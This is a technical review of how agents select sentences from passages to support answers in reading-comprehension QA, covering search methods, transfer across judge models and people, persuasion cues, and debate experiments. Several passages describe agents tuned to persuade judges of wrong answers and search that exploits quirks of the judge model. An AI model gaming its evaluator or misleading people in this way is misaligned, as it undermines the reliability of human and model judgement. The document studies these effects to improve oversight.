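If scoring sentences one at a time misleads the search, one remedy is to score the whole chain at once. Jhamtani and Clark tried this with Perez and colleagues' measure. They collected up to ten candidate pairs of facts for each of 9,980 science questions, and three crowd workers judged each pair. A BERT judge model then scored each pair by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer compared with no evidence. There was no greedy step, so no pair could be dropped because its facts looked useless separately.

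The scores were still poor. The reported metrics are F1, which combines precision (the share of selected items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the method selects), and AUC, the chance that a valid pair scores higher than an invalid one.

| Score for a pair of facts | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the judge's probability | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Search engine's word-matching score | 0.50 | 0.74 |
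| BERT trained on the workers' labels | 0.64 | 0.87 |

An AUC of 0.51 is barely better than chance. Jhamtani and Clark suggest that the measure suits passages with one relevant sentence among irrelevant ones, whereas all their candidate pairs were at least partly relevant.

The labels may be another reason. Workers could reject a pair because one of its facts justified the answer alone, and such a pair can raise the probability as much as a true chain does. Measuring the rise from the probability with no evidence does not distinguish the two. Comparing the pair with its better member would help. In the museum example, a and b together beat a alone by 0.69, while a and c together beat c alone by 0.01. Even a perfect search for the highest probability would therefore return many pairs that people do not accept as chains.

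Systems that learn from examples of chains account for how sentences depend on each other, but the benefits vary widely. Chen and colleagues compared a network that picks sentences one after another with a version that scores each sentence independently. Picking sentences in sequence raised answer F1 from 68.3 to 69.7 on HotpotQA, and from 54.3 to 56.0 on a harder subset. *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports a far larger effect in an exploratory test. Re-ranking passages with a model that scores each one separately cut the success rate from 78.8% to 9.1%, because it lowered the rank of the passages that link the question to the answer. The test used only 66 queries, chosen because the system's knowledge graph covered them well.

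Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, train a model to score a set of passages as a whole. They start from a correct set and make wrong ones by adding, removing or replacing a passage, so the model must learn to score a set with a missing link below a complete one. The set scores helped more on questions that needed more steps. Unlike a search that queries a judge, this training requires known correct sets.

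### Adding and erasing

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, kept the one-at-a-time search but changed the score. They wanted to stop models from guessing. For example, a model asked which country gained independence when World War II ended may answer "Korea" from a sentence that dates Korea's independence to 1945, because Korea is the only country mentioned. Training a model not to guess requires examples of complete and incomplete evidence, which Lee's group wanted to produce without human annotators.

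They compared two scores for adding a sentence s to the evidence set E, where S is the full passage:

adding score = p(a | E + s, q) − p(a | E, q)

combined score = adding score + p(a | S, q) − p(a | S without E and s, q)

The extra terms measure how far the probability falls when the selected sentences disappear from the passage. Only two of the four terms in the combined score depend on the candidate: the probability with s added to the evidence, and the probability on whatever is left of the passage. Subtracting the second from the first is therefore enough to rank the candidates. Applied to the museum example from an empty start, it gives:

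| Evidence so far | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 − 0.45 = −0.19 | 0.25 − 0.46 = −0.21 | 0.45 − 0.95 = −0.50 | a |
| a | – | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 | 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21 | b |

The decoy ranks last at the first step because the judge does very well without it. Sentence a ranks first because the other two sentences are of little use without it, and the search ends with the right pair.

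In the actual experiments, Lee and colleagues started from the sentence that contains the correct answer and added one sentence per round. They stopped when the best score fell below zero or after five rounds, since 99% of HotpotQA questions need fewer than six evidence sentences. They then compared the selections with the sentences that human annotators had marked:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
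|---|---|---|---|
| Adding score | 53.56 | 62.38 | 54.05 |
| Combined score | 61.09 | 86.59 | 69.35 |
| AIR, a retrieval method | 63.06 | 69.57 | 66.16 |
| Combined score, judge trained on single paragraphs | 57.50 | 63.71 | 56.76 |

AIR matches the words of question and text and needs no judge. It beat the adding score by 12 points of F1 and had the highest precision of all. Measured by F1, the adding score was no better than selecting every sentence. The two relevant paragraphs contained 6.45 sentences on average, of which people had marked 2.38, so selecting them all would have given a precision of about 37%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of roughly 54.

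The first two rows used the same judge, but its training gave the combined score an advantage over the adding score, so the 15-point gap is not a fully clean comparison of the two. The judge was a RoBERTa model, a successor to BERT. Lee's group first trained it for three epochs (passes through the data) on relevant paragraphs, irrelevant paragraphs and incomplete evidence, such as the answer sentence alone. To discourage guessing, they trained a second output layer to answer from incomplete evidence and pushed the main output away from that layer's predictions. After the third epoch, they ran the combined score on the judge, added the sets it selected to the training data, and trained for three more epochs. The final judge had therefore learned to be confident on the kind of set that the combined score picks.

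The last row of the table shows that the result depends heavily on the judge. The same combined score lost almost 13 points when the judge was a model trained on single paragraphs, whose training never required combining two. There is no result for the adding score with that model, so the experiment does not show how much erasing helps when the judge has not been trained on the selections.

The search starts with the answer sentence in E, so the erased passage never contains it. If the answer appears nowhere else, a model that answers by marking a span of text cannot mark it, whichever other sentences are missing. The erasing terms then add the same amount to every candidate's score. This cannot change the ranking, but it keeps the score above zero for longer, so the search selects more sentences. Selecting more sentences would raise recall but would not normally raise precision. Since precision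 also went up, later stopping is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The selected sets were useful for their original purpose. Including them in training raised the model's answer F1 from 68.51 to 70.21 on HotpotQA, and from 40.78 to 44.57 on 1,653 questions that the single-paragraph model had got completely wrong.

### Starting from the full passage

Backward selection only erases pieces of the input. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) start with the full input and repeatedly remove the piece whose loss leaves the model's output highest. In the museum example, the judge's probability is 0.45 without a, 0.46 without b and 0.95 without c, so the method removes c, the decoy, first and keeps a and b together.

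Backward selection works here because it tests each sentence while its partners are still present. Forward selection scores a before b has been added, so it can miss a's value, whereas backward selection keeps a because removing it lowers the answer's probability. Carter and colleagues argue for the same reason that backward selection handles interactions better, and they reject submodularity as an assumption about learned models. Their experiments compare backward selection with several ways of ranking features separately, but not with forward selection, so their argument rests more on this reasoning than on a direct test.

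The procedure removes every piece, records the order, and then puts pieces back, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches the required threshold. It does not stop removing pieces when the output first drops below the threshold, because removing another piece can raise the output again. Removing any single piece from the resulting set would bring the output below the threshold, but a smaller set may still exist. Suppose the museum passage also contained the sentence "The museum closes early on Thursdays". Removing it would barely lower the output while a and b were present, so backward selection might discard it early and keep a and b, even though that sentence alone would be enough.

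To find such alternatives, Carter's group hide each set they find and search the rest again, until the remaining input no longer supports the decision. In one beer review they found three separate groups of words, each sufficient for the model to predict a high aroma rating. Applied to passages, this method would find a second chain of evidence when a text supports its answer in two ways.

Backward selection takes more computation than a short forward search. Removing 18 sentences one by one takes 18 + 17 + … + 1 = 171 queries, compared with 51 for three forward picks, and the early queries include nearly the whole passage. But these nearly complete passages are more like the texts the judge was trained on than the isolated sentences that a forward search starts with.

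### Tracing sources through a conversation

All these methods assume that the pieces of evidence lie side by side in a fixed text. In a conversation with an AI agent, later messages often restate earlier ones, and the chain of evidence runs back through those messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on the agent's earlier finding that the customer was eligible, which rests on the customer's health reason and a booking record. The agent had found that record using a user ID the customer gave near the start.

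A method that scores all earlier messages in one pass gave the highest score to the message just before the claim. That message confirms the cancellation but does not mention insurance. Removing an original source may have little effect on the final claim because a later message already incorporates its content. Similarly, when a passage states a fact twice, removing one of the statements can have little effect.

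Tokengeist changes the target at each step. It works as follows:

1. It scores the earlier messages by their influence on the claim and keeps up to three.
2. If one of these is a message that the agent wrote, it becomes the new target, and the scoring starts again on the messages before it.
3. If one is the output of a tool, such as a database, the trace moves to the message in which the agent called the tool.
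4. A branch ends when it reaches a message from the user or the system's instructions, or after eight steps.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 claims from 622 conversations, using four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. With average attention weights as the score, a single pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and dataset, while recursive tracing found 82% to 94%. Recursive tracing also improved results with other scores, including Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method of removing random pieces of the context. That method recovered the links between messages almost as well as attention weights did, but it required 64 runs of the model for each scoring step.

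The improvement is large, and since it appears with every score the researchers tried, it comes mainly from the recursion. It is less certain what the traces represent. GPT models wrote the reference chains, and the researchers settled by hand only the 1.1% of cases in which no two versions agreed. In one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages, but the attention weights came from smaller models that processed the messages afterwards. Such a trace helps readers check a claim by showing where its information could have come from, but GPT-4.1 may have used the conversation differently.

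The recursion does not apply directly to an exam passage, because nobody derived sentence b of the museum example from sentence a. The change of target still applies. Once a is in the evidence set, the useful question changes from when the museum closes early to when the market takes place, and b answers that on its own.

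## Whether evidence that convinces one model convinces other models and people

A search agent tests its choices on the judge, so the sentence it selects can be expected to convince that judge. Separate tests are needed to show whether the sentence also convinces other models and whether it convinces people. Two BERT models trained on the same exams may share a weakness that no human reader has. Readers may also respond to a confident tone that has no effect on either model.

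### One sentence shown to people

Perez and colleagues tested people on 100 questions from RACE and 100 from DREAM. For every answer option, an agent picked one sentence to support it. Five crowd workers then answered the question after reading only that sentence, and the researchers counted how often the workers chose the supported option. This gave 2,000 answers per agent on RACE and 1,500 on DREAM. For comparison, workers also answered with no sentence, and three annotators picked the strongest sentence for each option by hand.

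The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the supported option, first for all options and then separately for right and wrong ones.

| Who picked the sentence | RACE, all | Right | Wrong | DREAM, all | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 25.0 | 52.5 | 15.8 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| Human annotators | 41.6 | 75.1 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search agent, word-matching judge | 38.0 | 71.4 | 26.9 | 43.4 | 75.2 | 27.6 |
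| Search agent, smaller BERT | 38.4 | 68.4 | 28.4 | 50.5 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Search agent, larger BERT | 40.1 | 71.0 | 29.9 | 52.3 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned agent predicting p | 42.0 | 74.6 | 31.1 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

The RACE figure with no sentence is 25.0% whatever people believe, because each of the four options is the target once and each worker chooses exactly one option. Every agent in the table beat that figure, so on average its sentences moved people towards its answers.

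When workers on RACE read sentences selected by the learned agent, they chose the supported answer 74.6% of the time if it was right and 31.1% of the time if it was wrong. Perez and colleagues conclude that agents support right answers more easily. But most of that gap existed before workers read any sentences, because many could guess the right answer from the question and options alone. The sentences added 22 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones. On the log-odds scale the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.88, though this is a rough calculation from averages over all the questions.

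The human-picked sentences provide the second baseline, which shows how much one sentence can achieve. Winning people over to only 31.1% of wrong answers looks poor until one sees that annotators who searched the same passages managed 30.4%. Many passages simply contain no good sentence for a wrong option. (An appendix to the paper gives the annotators' overall RACE figure as 38.1% instead of 41.6%. This must be a slip, because the same row gives 46.4% for middle-school questions and 39.5% for high-school ones, and the average has to lie between them.)

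The learned agent's lead over the annotators, 42.0% to 41.6%, is too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between two agents would have a standard error of about 1.6 points even if all 2,000 answers were independent, and the true uncertainty may well be larger because the answers come from only 100 questions. Workers also earned a bonus for answering more accurately than average, which gave them a reason to ignore a sentence that pointed to an answer they thought was wrong. The figures for wrong answers may therefore understate how well the sentences supported those answers.

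A more accurate judge did not always lead to more convincing evidence. On RACE, the smaller BERT judge is about twice as accurate as the word-matching judge in the table, yet their search agents convinced people almost equally often. BERT's advantage is clearer on DREAM, where most questions need more than one sentence, and on the RACE questions that require reasoning over several sentences. On those RACE questions, the larger BERT's search agent convinced people 42.0% of the time, level with the annotators, compared with 35.2% for the word-matching agent. Another agent, whose judge compares averaged word vectors, made people less likely to choose DREAM's wrong answers when it argued for them. People chose those answers 24.5% of the time after reading its sentences and 28.4% of the time with no sentence.

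### Transfer between judges

Perez and colleagues then replaced the workers with models. Each agent picked one sentence for every option in the whole RACE test set, and each judge answered from that sentence alone. Every agent beat the 25% baseline with every judge. Each agent was most successful with its own judge, and the same sentences tended to convince similar judges. The best learned agents, which predict either the probability or the gain, got judges other than their own to choose the answer they were supporting more than 46% of the time. The results on DREAM were similar.

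The selections do transfer, but the five judges were of only two kinds, with two BERT models and three word-matching methods. A sentence that repeats an option's wording will score well with all three word-matching methods, and perhaps with BERT too. Success across these judges is therefore weaker evidence that the selections generalize than five independent results would be.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a related test on newer models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion). They count a passage as useful to a model if the model answers a question wrongly without it and correctly with it. They gave each model its own useful passages, another model's, or passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. Every model did best with its own passages, second best with the human-marked ones and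 worst with another model's. On Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, Llama answered 36% of questions correctly without any passage, 70% with the human-marked passages and 80% with its own. The Qwen models did better with each other's passages than with Llama's, which fits the 2019 finding that similar evidence convinces similar models.

A model's own passages rank first partly because the researchers chose them by checking that the model answered correctly. Another model's passages rank last probably in part because the models differ in knowledge, rather than in which evidence convinces them. By this definition, a model has no useful passages for questions it can already answer, so if Llama can already answer a question and Qwen cannot, Llama's set contains nothing to help Qwen. The test also covers only correct answers, while half the interest of the 2019 test is in the wrong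 ones.

When a sentence convinces several models, their agreement may not be independent confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. The questions did not involve selected evidence, but if strong models tend towards the same wrong answers, a bad sentence that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others.

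### Search agents and learned agents compared

Oddly, the three learned agents, which imitate the smaller BERT judge, all convinced people more often on RACE than the agent that searched for evidence using that judge directly. The agent that predicts the search agent's choice convinced people 40.0% of the time, the one that predicts the probability 42.0% and the one that predicts the gain 41.1%, compared with 38.4% for the search agent.

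Perez and colleagues suggest that direct search sometimes finds a sentence that exploits a quirk of the judge, raising the answer's probability for a reason no reader would accept. A learned agent has to predict the judge's response from general patterns. Quirks are hard to predict, so it tends not to select sentences that exploit them.

The more a sentence raises the judge model's probability of the target answer, the more often a learned agent correctly predicts that search would choose that sentence. People also choose the target answer more often when the judge gives it a higher probability after reading the sentence. Learned agents are therefore most accurate on the sentences that people find most convincing.

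This support is indirect. When a learned agent correctly predicts the search agent's choice, both show people the same sentence, so the learned agent's advantage has to come from the cases where they choose differently. Neither trend shows that its choices are better in those cases, and comparing people's answers in them alone would be a more direct test. The results for right and wrong answers also fit the hypothesis poorly. The best learned agent beat search by 6.2 points on right answers but by only 2.7 on wrong ones. One would expect quirks to do most harm with wrong answers, because the passage often has little real evidence to compete with them.

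The transfer between judges is better support because a sentence that exploits one judge's quirk should fail with others. The learned agents' sentences were the most broadly convincing over the whole test set.

On DREAM, the learned agents were no better than search at convincing people. They reached between 48.2% and 50.0%, while search over the same judge reached 50.5%. Perez and colleagues think this is because DREAM has 14 times less training data than RACE. That is plausible, because a poorly trained agent fails to learn which sentences are good evidence as well as which ones exploit the judge's quirks. If so, training an agent to predict the judge helps only when there is enough data. Searching over a better judge was at least as useful as training an agent. The search agent that used the larger BERT reached 40.1% on RACE and had the best result of all on DREAM.

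*Jevidence* (2026) presents a newer evidence finder, trained on 44,747 questions and tested on seven other datasets, including HotpotQA. The finder is orders of magnitude faster than existing methods, and its rankings are closer to human annotations than theirs are. It also works on documents of about 37 text units after training on documents of about eight. But the annotations mark evidence for the correct answer, so they cannot show whether a sentence would persuade people of a wrong one.

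### What makes a text convincing to a language model

Neither of the 2019 tests identifies the features that make a sentence convincing. An early study of this question was Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*. They collected web paragraphs on both sides of controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's convincingness is its win rate:

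win rate of a paragraph = share of its contests in which the model gives the answer that the paragraph supports

The models, which included LLaMA-2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, responded mostly to relevance. Adding "The following text is about the question" and the question to the start of a paragraph raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the paragraph in a more objective style either had no effect or lowered the win rate. GPT-4 was a partial exception, since its choices did not correlate strongly with the similarity between question and paragraph. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were, but the ratings had little to do with the win rates, so they are a poor substitute for changing the evidence and observing how the answer changes.

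One group of researchers concluded that models ignore features that people care about. However, they took people's preferences from earlier studies of website credibility and did not show anyone the paragraphs they gave the models, so the comparison with people is indirect.

In later work, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how the source of information affects models' answers. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or thing, and measured how far the probability of an answer changed when they attributed each table to a source. A search agent measures the same kind of gain. Most models preferred information from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim of a less preferred source could reverse the preference. In evidence selection, a second sentence that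 repeats the first may therefore raise the judge's probability without adding information.

Current models differ greatly in how they respond to such cues. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, showed 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record than the other. They then swapped the two records and measured how many percentage points the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better record. In other scenarios, they varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. Five of their results show the range:

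| Model | Identifies the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All five models can identify which source has the better record, but this information completely determines GPT-6 Sol's choices and has no effect on Qwen3.8's. A sentence about a witness's record would therefore be excellent evidence for GPT-6 Sol but useless for Qwen3.8. Models from the same developer can also behave differently, as the two OpenAI models do. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) also found that models settle conflicts in their own systematic ways, and that they follow the more recent information more consistently than explicit statements about reliability.

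These experiments use conflicts that the text does not resolve. When Zhang's group added a trusted record that resolved the conflict, all five models in the table chose correctly at least 96% of the time. Differences between judges should therefore matter less when a sentence states the answer than when it only makes the answer more likely.

### Agreement between current models and people

Recent comparisons with people use different designs from the 2019 study, in which models and people read the same selected sentence. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their view. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and asked eight models, in the role of the original poster, whether each reply had changed their view. The models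 were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 agreed most with the original posters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of models agreed with each other more, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548.

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. New content made a reply more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models, which favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. This resembles the preference for relevance that Wan and colleagues found in older models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of the models' simulated posters, but such replies made up only 1% of the collection.

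The low agreement does not prove that models are unusually bad judges of persuasion. Each label records whether one person changed their mind, and another reader might disagree with that person just as often. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed about the persuasiveness of arguments only 56% of the time, while a language model agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority view is less erratic than one person's. A fairer comparison left out one person at a time, and in 84% of cases the model agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the excluded person did.

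Models and readers also pick out different sentences. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared 18 model set-ups with 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made in 120 web documents. The median agreement between two models was 2.3 times the agreement between readers, though the smallest models agreed with each other only about as much as readers did. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader would. The readers were highlighting for their own purposes, not looking for support for a given answer, so their highlights naturally varied. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o marked fewer evidence sentences for reading-comprehension questions than human experts did, often only one. Because models agree with each other more than with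 people, a sentence that succeeds with several current models is probably less likely to succeed with readers than those results suggest.

People's approval is also an imperfect standard. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Comments containing a fallacy averaged 2.40 with no author label and 3.35 when labeled as written by a human. The labels had almost no effect on the ratings given by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

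## Answering a question from the selected sentences alone

A sentence chosen to support one answer is a poor basis for answering the question. In the single-sentence test, such sentences moved people towards wrong answers as well as right ones, and someone who reads only one side's sentence can't tell how good the evidence for the other options is. If agents select a sentence for every option, a reader who sees them all can compare the evidence. This method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer in advance. It can work even if the judge model gets the question wrong, as long as the agent for the correct option finds a good sentence.

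### Free-for-all and round robin

Perez and colleagues tried two ways of combining the agents' choices. In the free-for-all, the agents for all the options build one pool of evidence. At each turn, every agent picks the sentence that would most raise the probability of its own answer, given the pool so far:

next sentence for answer i = argmax p(i | pool + s, q), over all sentences s in the passage

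The agents pick at the same time, and a sentence that two of them pick enters the pool only once. An agent that reselects a sentence is no longer guaranteed to keep its current probability, because the other agents' sentences can lower it. From the second turn on, an agent's best choice may be a sentence that weakens a rival's evidence.

In the round robin, the agents compete in pairs, which makes six contests for a question with four options. Each pair builds a pool of its own by the same rule, and the judge reads that pool. The final score of an answer is its average probability over the contests in which its agent took part:

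score(i) = [sum over all j other than i of p(i | E(i) + E(j), q)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and E(i) and E(j) are the sentences that the two agents contributed. An invented example with three options shows how the averaging works:

| Contest | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.10) |
| A against C | 0.40 | (0.05) | 0.55 |
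| B against C | (0.10) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Score** | **0.525** | **0.375** | **0.475** |

The numbers in brackets do not count because the agent for that answer was not in the contest. Answer A wins overall despite losing to C, so one sentence with an unusually strong effect on the judge does not necessarily decide the question. The scores rank the answers but are not probabilities, since they add up to 1.375.

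### A passage about fires

One of the RACE passages is about fire as a friend and an enemy of man. The question asks what causes many big fires, and the options are cigarettes, the fires themselves, dry grass and people's carelessness. Near the start, the passage gives carelessness as the cause. It then mentions a lighted cigarette thrown from a car or train window, a broken bottle lying on dry grass, and fires that start on their own, as when rotting hay heats up and bursts into flames.

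Each of the four agents found a sentence that, shown alone, made the judge choose that agent's option. People who read only one of these sentences also chose the option it supported. When people read all four sentences, they chose the correct option, carelessness.

The wrong options are tempting because the passage connects each of them with fires. Someone who reads only that a fire can start on its own cannot tell that the passage describes this as an exception. The statement about carelessness nearly repeats the question's wording, and the cigarette looks like an example of carelessness rather than a competing answer when the two are read together.

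### How well people answer

Perez and colleagues tested the free-for-all on 100 questions from each dataset, with five people answering each question. Every agent picked one sentence, and people read the combined sentences in passage order. On average they saw 3.3 of 18.2 sentences on RACE and 2.4 of 12.2 on DREAM, or about a fifth of the text. Each agent had only one turn and chose before any sentences were pooled, so none could respond to another. The test therefore measures the value of seeing evidence for every option, but does not show whether competition improves the evidence.

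| What people read | RACE, % correct | DREAM, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3 | 93.0 |
| Opening sentences of the passage | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| Sentences picked by human annotators | 73.5 | 82.3 |
| Sentences most similar to the question (word vectors) | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| Search agents, word-overlap judge | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| Search agents, word-vector judge | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Search agents, smaller BERT | 69.9 | 83.8 |
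| Search agents, larger BERT | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Learned agents predicting p | 71.6 | 77.8 |
| Learned agents predicting the gain | 65.7 | 81.5 |

The paper's main result is that people who read only the selected sentences, a fifth of the text, kept about 90% of their accuracy. They scored 73.2% instead of 82.3% on RACE and 83.8% instead of 93.0% on DREAM. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the selections, since people got 52.5% and 43.3% right without any text. Still, the selected sentences preserved about 70% of the full passage's improvement over no text on RACE and 81% on DREAM.

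The two headline figures come from different agents. The 73.2% on RACE comes from agents that look for the sentence whose words best match each answer option. Although their judges are crude, people answered about as well from the sentences these agents picked as from those annotators picked. The BERT search agents gave 69.9% and 72.4%, and taking the sentences most similar to the question, without looking at the options, gave 69.7%. With 500 answers per method, a gap of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.9 even if all the answers are independent, so these results don't prove that matching words is better, but they give no sign that a neural judge helps on RACE. A human reader can understand the relevant sentences, so the selector only has to find them, and matching words often does that.

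The case for a neural judge is stronger on DREAM, where the smaller BERT's agents beat similarity to the question by 4.7 points. But this was the best result of eight sets of agents, and accuracy was only 75.0% with the larger BERT's agents, even though the larger BERT is the more accurate judge. Perez and colleagues explain that the larger BERT's agents were better at supporting wrong answers and worse at supporting right ones. The method does carry this risk, because stronger evidence for a wrong option makes the pool more misleading, but the explanation does not fit the other agents well. In the single-sentence test on DREAM, the word-vector agents had the widest gap between right and wrong answers, at 51 points, compared with 42.5 for the learned agents that predict the gain. Yet people answered more accurately with the learned agents' pooled sentences.

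### How well models answer

Perez and colleagues tested whether selected sentences help a judge model with material harder than its training data. They trained a smaller BERT judge on RACE passages of at most 12 sentences and tested it on RACE and DREAM passages of at least 27 sentences. They trained another on middle-school questions and tested it on high-school questions. They selected sentences with the round robin, which had worked better than the free-for-all in preliminary experiments.

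| What the judge reads | Long RACE passages | Long DREAM dialogues | High-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 44.1 | 65.0 | 50.7 |
| Random sentences | 44.7 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
| Search agents, word-overlap judge | 47.9 | 64.6 | 51.0 |
| Search agents, word-vector judge | 50.2 | 64.2 | 50.8 |
| Search agents, BERT | 49.6 | 68.9 | 53.0 |
| Learned agents predicting p | 50.0 | 66.9 | 51.9 |
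| Full passage, judge trained on all of RACE | 60.0 | 71.2 | 63.2 |

On long RACE passages, the judge did better with sentences chosen by any kind of agent than with the full text, and it did best with those from the simple word-vector agents. BERT agents were better on DREAM and on the high-school questions, where the gain was only 2.3 points. That gain came from the kinds of question the judge had handled worst with the full passage, while it did worse on questions that only require matching words. Training on more varied passages helped far more than selecting sentences did, as the last row shows.

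Several features of the experiment favour the agents. Perez and colleagues tried between three and six turns per agent and report the best setting. They gave the random selections a similar choice of lengths, but tested the full passage in only one setting. The round robin also averages over several runs of the judge, which can steady a model's answers whichever sentences it is given. The method does not save computation, because for a 30-sentence passage and six turns, BERT search agents need about 750 queries to answer a question that the judge could otherwise answer in one.

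Perez and colleagues conclude from the random selections that shorter input does not fully explain the gain on long passages. The agents' lead of three to six points over random sentences shows that the choice of sentences matters. But random cutting both shortens the text and removes evidence. It lowered the judge's accuracy from 57.4% to 49.2% on short passages but did not lower it on long ones. The benefit of a shorter text may have made up for the lost evidence, or the judge may have been using so little of the long passages that removing sentences made little difference.

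Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, separates the two effects for current models. One of his tests, BABILong, hides simple facts about people, places and objects in the prose of old books. He cut the prompts to a quarter of their length, either by removing the middle or by removing only the filler:

| Model | Full text | Middle removed | Full text (second run) | Only filler removed |
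|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 93.3% | 95.0% |

Arjmandi's selection was nearly perfect because he found the facts with a pattern based on the test's small vocabulary. No evidence agent is guaranteed to select that well, yet even this selection did not detectably help the two strongest models. Much of the 2019 gains may therefore be due to the judge's weakness. However, *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text substantially lowered accuracy on questions that combine several facts, including for larger models, but had little effect when the answer was a single span of the text.

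Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the score of "Berlin", although the added sentence suggests no other capital. They traced part of this effect to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Blocking about 1% of the heads from attending to the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. They tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

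### Adding arguments to the evidence

The agents only quote the passage. Debaters also explain what their quotations show, which might help readers or give a skilled advocate more ways to mislead them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations help. They hired writers to defend either the correct or a tempting wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each writer chose one to three snippets of the story and wrote an argument of up to 500 characters. Other people then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the full story available in every condition.

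On questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, people were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the snippets. Adding the arguments did not raise accuracy further (71.7%). The writers had composed these arguments independently, without replying to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. People chose correctly 74.8% of the time with snippets alone and 72.2% with the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

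Debate looks much better when the judge cannot see the text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about stories that were hidden from the judges, using quotations that a program checked against the original. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from a single advocate and 60% with neither. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell when single advocates were made more persuasive, but rose when both debaters were. Evidence selection also optimises for persuasion, so these results suggest that a selector tuned to convince is safer when every answer option has its own selector.

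Much of the advantage comes from having both cases on the table. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, broke it down on the same kind of hidden story:

| What the judge model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The case for one answer | 68% |
| The case for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together | 75% |
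| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points appear before either side has seen the other's case. This result supports the basic design of the free-for-all, although these cases contained arguments as well as quotations.

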